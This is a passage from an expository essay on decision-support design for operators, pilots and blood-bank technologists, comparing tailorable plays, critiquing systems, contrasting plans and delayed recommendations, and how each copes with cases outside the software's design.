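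The group limited to one priority found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the main order was to search. But three of its members destroyed a hostile target while this was forbidden, and nobody in the other groups did. An exact test of three in ten against none in twenty gives a probability of about 0.03, but the test was chosen after the result was known. Operators limited to one priority changed the objective about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those who could combine priorities. Clare and colleagues suggest that this switching made errors more likely. Restrictive tailoring may therefore create extra work and mistakes.

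Participants who could combine priorities seemed to keep better track of the mission. After receiving new intelligence, they reclassified unknown targets more accurately than the fixed group, and in the changing mission they responded faster to two of the messages used to measure spare attention. The groups did not differ in how much time they spent busy or how busy they rated themselves, so the extra control did not noticeably add to the workload.

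They also rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their measured performance was no better. Satisfaction with the planner's plans did not differ between the groups. The study did not measure trust separately, but the written comments show that having control over the planner did not guarantee trust. One participant who could combine priorities wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

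In an earlier experiment by Forest and others, summarised by Clare and colleagues, preference and performance differed even more sharply. Six people planned drone missions, with instructions to destroy valuable targets quickly. The plans that scored best on target value and time came from a version of the planner whose objective nobody could change, but participants gave their highest ratings to the version with the most control. They said afterwards that they had also weighed risk and other factors, so the changes that lowered their scores may have improved the plans by their own criteria. An airline that let dispatchers change the weights would face the same disagreement over how to score the results.

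### Where tailoring stops working

To repair a poorly fitting plan, an operator has to notice the misfit, find a setting that corrects it, and make the change in time. Suppose operators notice half of all misfits, the software has settings to correct 60% of those, and operators make the change in time for 80% of the ones it can correct. They will repair 24% of all misfits. Adding settings until the software can correct every misfit raises the figure only to 40%, because operators still don't notice half of the misfits.

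The experiments so far made changes in the situation easy to notice. In Clare's study, a message announced each change of priorities, and each new order had a matching option on the screen. NASA scripted its emergencies and supplied plays for them. Neither experiment compared a fixed play with an adjustable one in a situation the designers had not foreseen, so neither shows how much tailoring reduces brittleness in such cases.

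Automatic alerts may not help operators notice that the objective should change, either. In Clare's simulator, a button flashed when the planner found a plan that scored at least 5% better than the current one. The planner scored both plans against the current objective, so the button could alert the operator to a better way of exploring but not to the need for an objective other than exploring.

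Expressing the correction can be impossible even for someone who has noticed the problem. With a weighted score, the advantage of plan A over plan B is the sum, over all the factors, of

weight × (A's value − B's value)

If option B is at least as good as option A on every factor in the model, no set of positive weights will rank A above B, even if A is much safer for a reason the model leaves out. Howe and others ran into this problem when building a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network. According to Clare and colleagues, Howe's team found it hard to write down a person's full objective in advance, partly because people don't weigh factors in a simple additive way. Their program recommended a schedule that broke some constraints and left the user to alter it directly.

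The flight planner that sent pilots between two Texas storms had no setting for doubt about the forecast. Relaxing the weather limits would have helped, but pilots worried about the storms saw that as asking for a rougher ride. A setting for the minimum distance from any predicted storm would have let pilots act on their doubt, but the designers would have had to anticipate the need for it. Without one, pilots had to draw the route by hand.

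The time available limits what people can do with the settings they have. Miller notes that calling a play is extremely quick, adding instructions takes longer, and negotiating a plan with the machine takes longer still, though negotiating may produce a better result. If a tailored play does useful work 25% faster than the standard one, and nothing happens while the operator sets it up, tailoring gets more done only if the setup takes less than a fifth of the time available. That limit is four minutes in a 20-minute search and one minute in a five-minute emergency.

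An operator can avoid that delay by starting the standard play and changing it while it runs. This works for the hiker, since a widely spaced search is better than none. It would be a mistake when the helicopter is in the northern third, because the drones would be in its way before the operator had finished marking the area off-limits.

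## Experiments that keep people generating the plan

In tailoring, the software or a play's designer makes the plan, and the operator has to notice what is wrong with it. Researchers have also tried leaving more of the planning to people, hoping that building a plan will lead them to ask questions they would not ask when checking a finished one.

The table describes four ways to divide the work. Its last column applies each design to Case 3 of the pilot experiment, in which the planner suggested flying east between two severe Texas storms.

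| Design | Who proposes first | What the computer returns | Result in Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated consequences | The person | Time, fuel and predicted turbulence for that plan | Good figures for the eastern route |
| Critiquing | The person | Comments on that plan | Depends on how the critic judges a route |
| Contrasting plans | The computer | Several different plans | An eastern and a western route together |
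| Advice after commitment | The person | A recommendation, once the person has recorded an answer | The eastern route, after the pilot has chosen a route |

### Calculating the consequences of a person's plan

Layton and colleagues describe how one pilot with the sketching-only planner handled Case 1. He drew a route north of the storms and found that it saved time and fuel compared with the original plan. While drawing a second route to the south, he remarked that the storm might move further south than forecast, and he shifted the route to allow for that. The software had no way to represent this doubt about the forecast. The computer calculated that the southern route was much longer, so he chose the northern one.

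A pilot who could request routes worked in a different order. He looked at the radar, said he wanted to go north, and asked the computer for a route. When it appeared, he said it looked about like what he had in mind. Thinking first protects only the parts of a plan that a person has thought about, and this pilot had decided only which side of the storm to pass. The computer's route set the distance from it.

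*Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid* (Watts, Christmann and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier prototype by Chen and Pritchett, the Emergency Flight Planner. In one mode, the pilot entered a plan first, and the software predicted and evaluated the flight path. In another mode, the software loaded a path first, and the pilot could accept, modify or delete it. Tests of the prototype highlighted the need for computer-generated plans to follow the structure and objectives that pilots use themselves.

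When a computer calculates the consequences of a plan, it misses whatever its model leaves out. The participant who sketched a route between the Texas storms came up with that poor plan unaided, and the computer's figures gave him no reason to reconsider. To warn him, the software would have needed either a measure of the uncertainty about the storms or some way to comment on his reasoning.

### Comments instead of answers in the blood bank

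Critiquing adds comments of this kind, and its best-known tests come from hospital blood banks. Before some transfusions, technologists must identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could attack donated red cells. They mix the patient's plasma with samples of red cells whose antigens, or surface markers, are known, and see which samples react. If a sample carrying an antigen doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out the matching antibody. Repeating this across the samples leaves a short list of candidates.

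The method assumes that an antibody will cause a visible reaction if it is present. A weak antibody may not, so a program that applies the usual rule could cross off the right answer in a case it was not designed for.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, compared two roles for the computer in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. The study dates from the 1990s, but the publisher posted it online in 2020. In one version, the computer completed subtasks whenever the technologist asked. In the other, the technologists did the analysis themselves while the computer monitored and criticised their work. Technologists made 29% more errors with the version that completed subtasks.

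The technologists chose when to use the automation, and it did only part of the job, yet the errors were more frequent than when people did the whole analysis themselves. One possible reason is that someone who crosses off the candidates one at a time looks at each reaction and may notice that all of them are faint. With a shortened list, that person would have to think of a missing antibody without any hint from the list.

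The 29% figure is relative. For every 100 errors technologists made with the critiquing version, they made 129 with the other. The percentage doesn't show whether errors were common or rare, or whether the extra ones came from cases outside the program's competence. The study also compared only two kinds of help, so it can't establish whether either was better than working alone.

A later evaluation, *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995), filled part of that gap by comparing technologists who used a critiquing program with technologists who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005).

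Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the overall result. A combined figure is less informative about brittleness, because a large benefit in ordinary cases can hide harm in an unusual one. In an invented example, two groups of 16 people work on the same four cases, and each person solves all four. Without the critic, 10 people get each case wrong. With it, nobody gets the first three cases wrong, but 12 people get the fourth wrong because it breaks one of the critic's assumptions. Total errors fall from 40 to 12, and a simple test on the combined counts gives a probability well below 1 in 100,000 that chance alone would produce a difference this large, yet people using the critic do slightly worse on the unusual case. The case outside the program's competence needs its own comparison with the unaided group, and with groups this small only a large effect would be clear.

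The studies suggest that critiquing is better than both automatic subtasks and no help, but they don't show whether automatic subtasks are better than no help. In the example with 100 and 129 errors, unaided technologists might make 110 errors or 200. If they made 200, a hospital that could not afford to build a critic would still benefit overall from the automated assistant.

### When the critic has the same blind spot

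Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, distinguishes an ordinary expert system, which produces a solution from a description of the problem, from a critic, which also takes the person's own solution and comments on it. With a critic, people don't have to accept or reject an answer that they had no part in developing and may not fully understand. A critic can also be useful with limited knowledge. For example, a program that has only the minimum runway length for each aircraft can't plan a diversion, but it can flag a pilot's choice of a runway that is too short.

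Irandoust argues that critics can "in principle" deal with brittle cases. Whether they do so in practice depends partly on how they judge a solution. A differential critic works out its own answer and comments on how the person's differs. An analytical critic examines the person's answer, for example by checking it against rules, without needing its own.

The difference would have mattered a great deal over Texas. A differential critic using the flight planner with its strictest weather limits would have computed the eastern route, objected to the routes of the nine sketchers who avoided the gap between the storms, and approved the route of the one who flew into it. An analytical critic would have caught the bad route if it had a rule about keeping a minimum distance from storms. Without such a rule, it probably would not have objected to that route, though it might have flagged the turbulence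 on the better one.

A critic's overall effect depends on how often it repairs poor plans and how often it spoils good ones. The final share of poor plans is

p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × w

where p is the share of cases in which the person's first plan is poor, c is the share of those plans that the critic's comments lead the person to fix, and w is the share of good plans that mistaken comments lead the person to replace with poor ones. In this invented example, 30% of first plans are poor.

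| Situation | Poor plans fixed (c) | Good plans spoiled (w) | Final share of poor plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the critic's competence | 80% | 1% | 6.7% |
| Outside it, and the critic makes no comment | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Outside it, and the critic objects to good plans | 0% | 15% | 40.5% |

A critic that makes no comment leaves people with the plan they already had, so it can fail more safely than an aid that always gives an answer. It loses that advantage if it objects to sound plans with the same confidence it shows in ordinary cases. People may also come to treat the absence of a comment as approval. If they therefore checked their own work less and the share of poor first plans rose to 35%, a critic that made no comment would leave them worse off than having no critic.

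The timing of criticism affects how much of a plan people can still repair. A critic can be active, commenting as soon as it detects a problem, or it can wait for the user to ask. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics* describes research on design software in which people often asked for criticism only once they thought the design was finished, when fixing it was impractical. An active critic worked better in a later study. The blood-bank critic was also active and commented while technologists were still narrowing down the candidates.

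A dispatcher might have similar trouble with a critic that flags a problem with a route only after the dispatcher has calculated the fuel and briefed the captain, because much of that work would have to be redone. But a critic that comments on every leg would interrupt a dispatcher following many other flights. Irandoust notes that users may see critics as interfering with their goals, although they may accept criticism more easily from a computer than from a colleague because nobody else has to know about it.

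### Showing several different plans

A person who sketches one route and stops may never consider the other side of the storm. Layton and colleagues therefore proposed that the computer show the best plan of each class, such as the best northern and southern routes. The person would still have to choose between them, which takes some thought about how they differ. The four sketchers who took the southern route in Case 2 would at least have seen the northern one as well, which was faster and used less fuel.

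Layton and colleagues also warned that users might fixate on the options they were shown. A list of two routes looks like a complete list, so a person who rejects one may simply take the other. Several pilots in Case 3 had already done something similar after finding turbulence on the western route.

Choosing the best plan in each class creates another problem, because the computer uses the same model to choose them all. In an invented example, routes that pass 10, 30 and 50 miles from a storm use 100, 250 and 400 pounds of extra fuel, whichever side they take. The most efficient route on each side therefore passes 10 miles from the storm. The two routes look very different on the dispatcher's map, but they depend on the same forecast, and if the storm spreads 15 miles in every direction, both run into it.

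A planner could instead choose plans that depend on different assumptions. It could compute one route from the forecast and another that would stay clear even if every storm grew by 30 miles. In the example, the second route would use 150 or 300 pounds more fuel than the first, depending on how much clearance remained, and the dispatcher could decide whether the protection was worth the extra fuel. This would help with uncertain storms, because the designers already know that forecasts can be wrong. It would not produce a route to the nearest hospital if the planner had no information about hospitals.

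Airliners already carry lists of this kind. Watts and colleagues describe a page in the Boeing 777's flight computer that shows four possible diversion airports at a time, in order of arrival time. They point out that the best choice may be missing because the list includes only airports where the aircraft can land normally. In a severe emergency, a pilot may be willing to use a runway that is too short for the usual safety margins. The list also can't account for damage such as a jammed elevator, the control surface that raises and lowers the nose.

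Watts and colleagues built a prototype that scored each possible landing site between zero and one on several factors and combined the scores into a ranking. Airline pilots could turn a simple dial to sort the sites in different ways. With the prototype, they chose better sites in most of the emergencies tested. They took longer on average but were faster in unfamiliar emergencies.

The difference in speed makes sense if experienced pilots already have a plan for a familiar emergency and a list only gives them more to read. In an unfamiliar emergency, they first have to find the options, which the list provides. If the same is true of other tasks, contrasting plans would slow people down most in routine cases and save time in the unusual ones, where people most need help.

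However, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the ranking is wrong. The researchers entered fixed scores based on an expert's opinion instead of having the prototype calculate them during the test. They graded the pilots' choices against the ranking of a single expert, a commercial pilot with more than 20,000 flight hours who had also helped design the scenarios so that each had one clear best answer. If the same expert supplied both the scores and the ranking, as seems likely, agreeing with the aid was nearly the same as being right. The results show that pilots could use good information in this form, but nobody tested them with a list that put the wrong airport first.

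### Recommendations after a person has answered

An aid can also withhold its recommendation until the person has recorded an answer. In Case 3, nine of the ten sketchers avoided the gap between the storms. Suppose all ten had then seen the computer's eastern route and been allowed to change their minds. Three of the nine would have had to switch from a good route to a bad one to match the four poor choices in the automatic group. Some might have switched, since the western route had visible turbulence and the eastern one did not. But each would already have had a complete route of their own to defend, and a reason to ask why the computer's was different.

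The advice could still help in ordinary cases. A sketcher who had chosen the southern route in Case 2 would have seen that the northern one was eight minutes shorter. The main attraction of the design is that people judge the situation independently first and can still correct an inefficient plan afterwards. It works less well if people defend their first answer out of pride, or type in anything just to reach the recommendation.

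In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with 199 people deciding how to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary suggestions accompanied by explanations, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so such designs may do least for the people most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

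The experiment predates the wide use of chatbots, and choosing ingredients is very different from planning a flight. Its result on preferences will probably hold up better than its other results, because people have an obvious reason to dislike a tool that makes them work before it helps. An airline that chose between designs by user satisfaction might reject the one that best protected it from bad advice.

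### Supporting pilots throughout a diversion

A computer that gives advice only after a person has committed to a choice doesn't help with the earlier work of gathering information and deciding what matters. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied a different arrangement with 32 professional pilots who had to choose diversions. It compared ranked recommendations given at the end of the decision with continuous support that helps pilots gather and assess information throughout.

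According to the researchers, a pilot who receives a recommendation starts from the conclusion and works backwards to see whether it is justified, while a pilot with continuous support works forwards from the situation to a choice. Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support could help pilots think more about what lies beyond the system's limits, which they need to do when an event falls outside the cases it was designed for.

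Pilots were also faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. Keeping people engaged therefore need not slow them down, if the software makes information easier to find and leaves the judgement to them. But forward reasoning could also be disrupted, possibly because a recommendation gives pilots a conclusion to check before they have finished their assessment. The fastest arrangement may not be the best protection against a poor recommendation.

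The study's evidence comes partly from what pilots said, and thinking about more factors does not guarantee a better choice of airport. A pilot might consider passengers' onward connections, the hospital data missing from an aid and the length of the runway, and still weigh them badly. Continuous support can also leave out relevant factors, and if it highlights wind and runway length throughout a flight, pilots may learn to look at those and forget what it never shows.

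### What it costs to keep people engaged

Asking for a plan first takes time on every case, even when the aid's advice would have been good. If it adds three minutes to each flight, a dispatcher with 20 flights has an extra hour of work. A busy dispatcher may then spend less time on the one flight that needs attention, or approve a hurried first plan to move on.

People also plan routine cases less efficiently than software does. Four of the ten sketchers in Case 2 used about 3% more fuel than necessary, which averages to 1.2% across the group. Over thousands of ordinary flights, the extra fuel is a large and certain expense that must be weighed against protection from a rare failure. Critiquing or late advice can save some of that fuel, but only if people are willing to revise their plans.

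The person's own plan may also be the dangerous one. Watts and colleagues review research suggesting that stress can make a pilot fixate on a single solution, look at less information and fail to compare alternatives. The same pressures can lead a pilot to ignore an automated tool or rely on it too heavily. A design that requires people to plan unaided first in an emergency therefore depends on an ability that stress may already have weakened. This is a good argument for showing contrasting options early when time is short and asking people to plan first when they have time to think.

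An airline could limit the extra time by requiring a first plan only on days with unstable storms. That rule would have covered Case 3, but it would miss a heart attack on a clear day, because the rule also depends on what its designers anticipated. Requiring a first plan on a random tenth of flights would avoid that dependence. This would add about six minutes a day for a dispatcher with 20 flights. It would cover only a tenth of the unforeseen cases, but it would keep the dispatcher in practice at planning without a suggestion.

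Practice at making decisions may matter as much as the individual decisions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 628 people in which an AI explained how its choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. Compared with people who received ordinary explanations of the AI's choice, these participants became better at making decisions on their own, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The system predicted the person's answer instead of asking for it, so people didn't have to spend time proposing one first. In a case the system wasn't designed for, though, this prediction could be wrong as well as the AI's choice.
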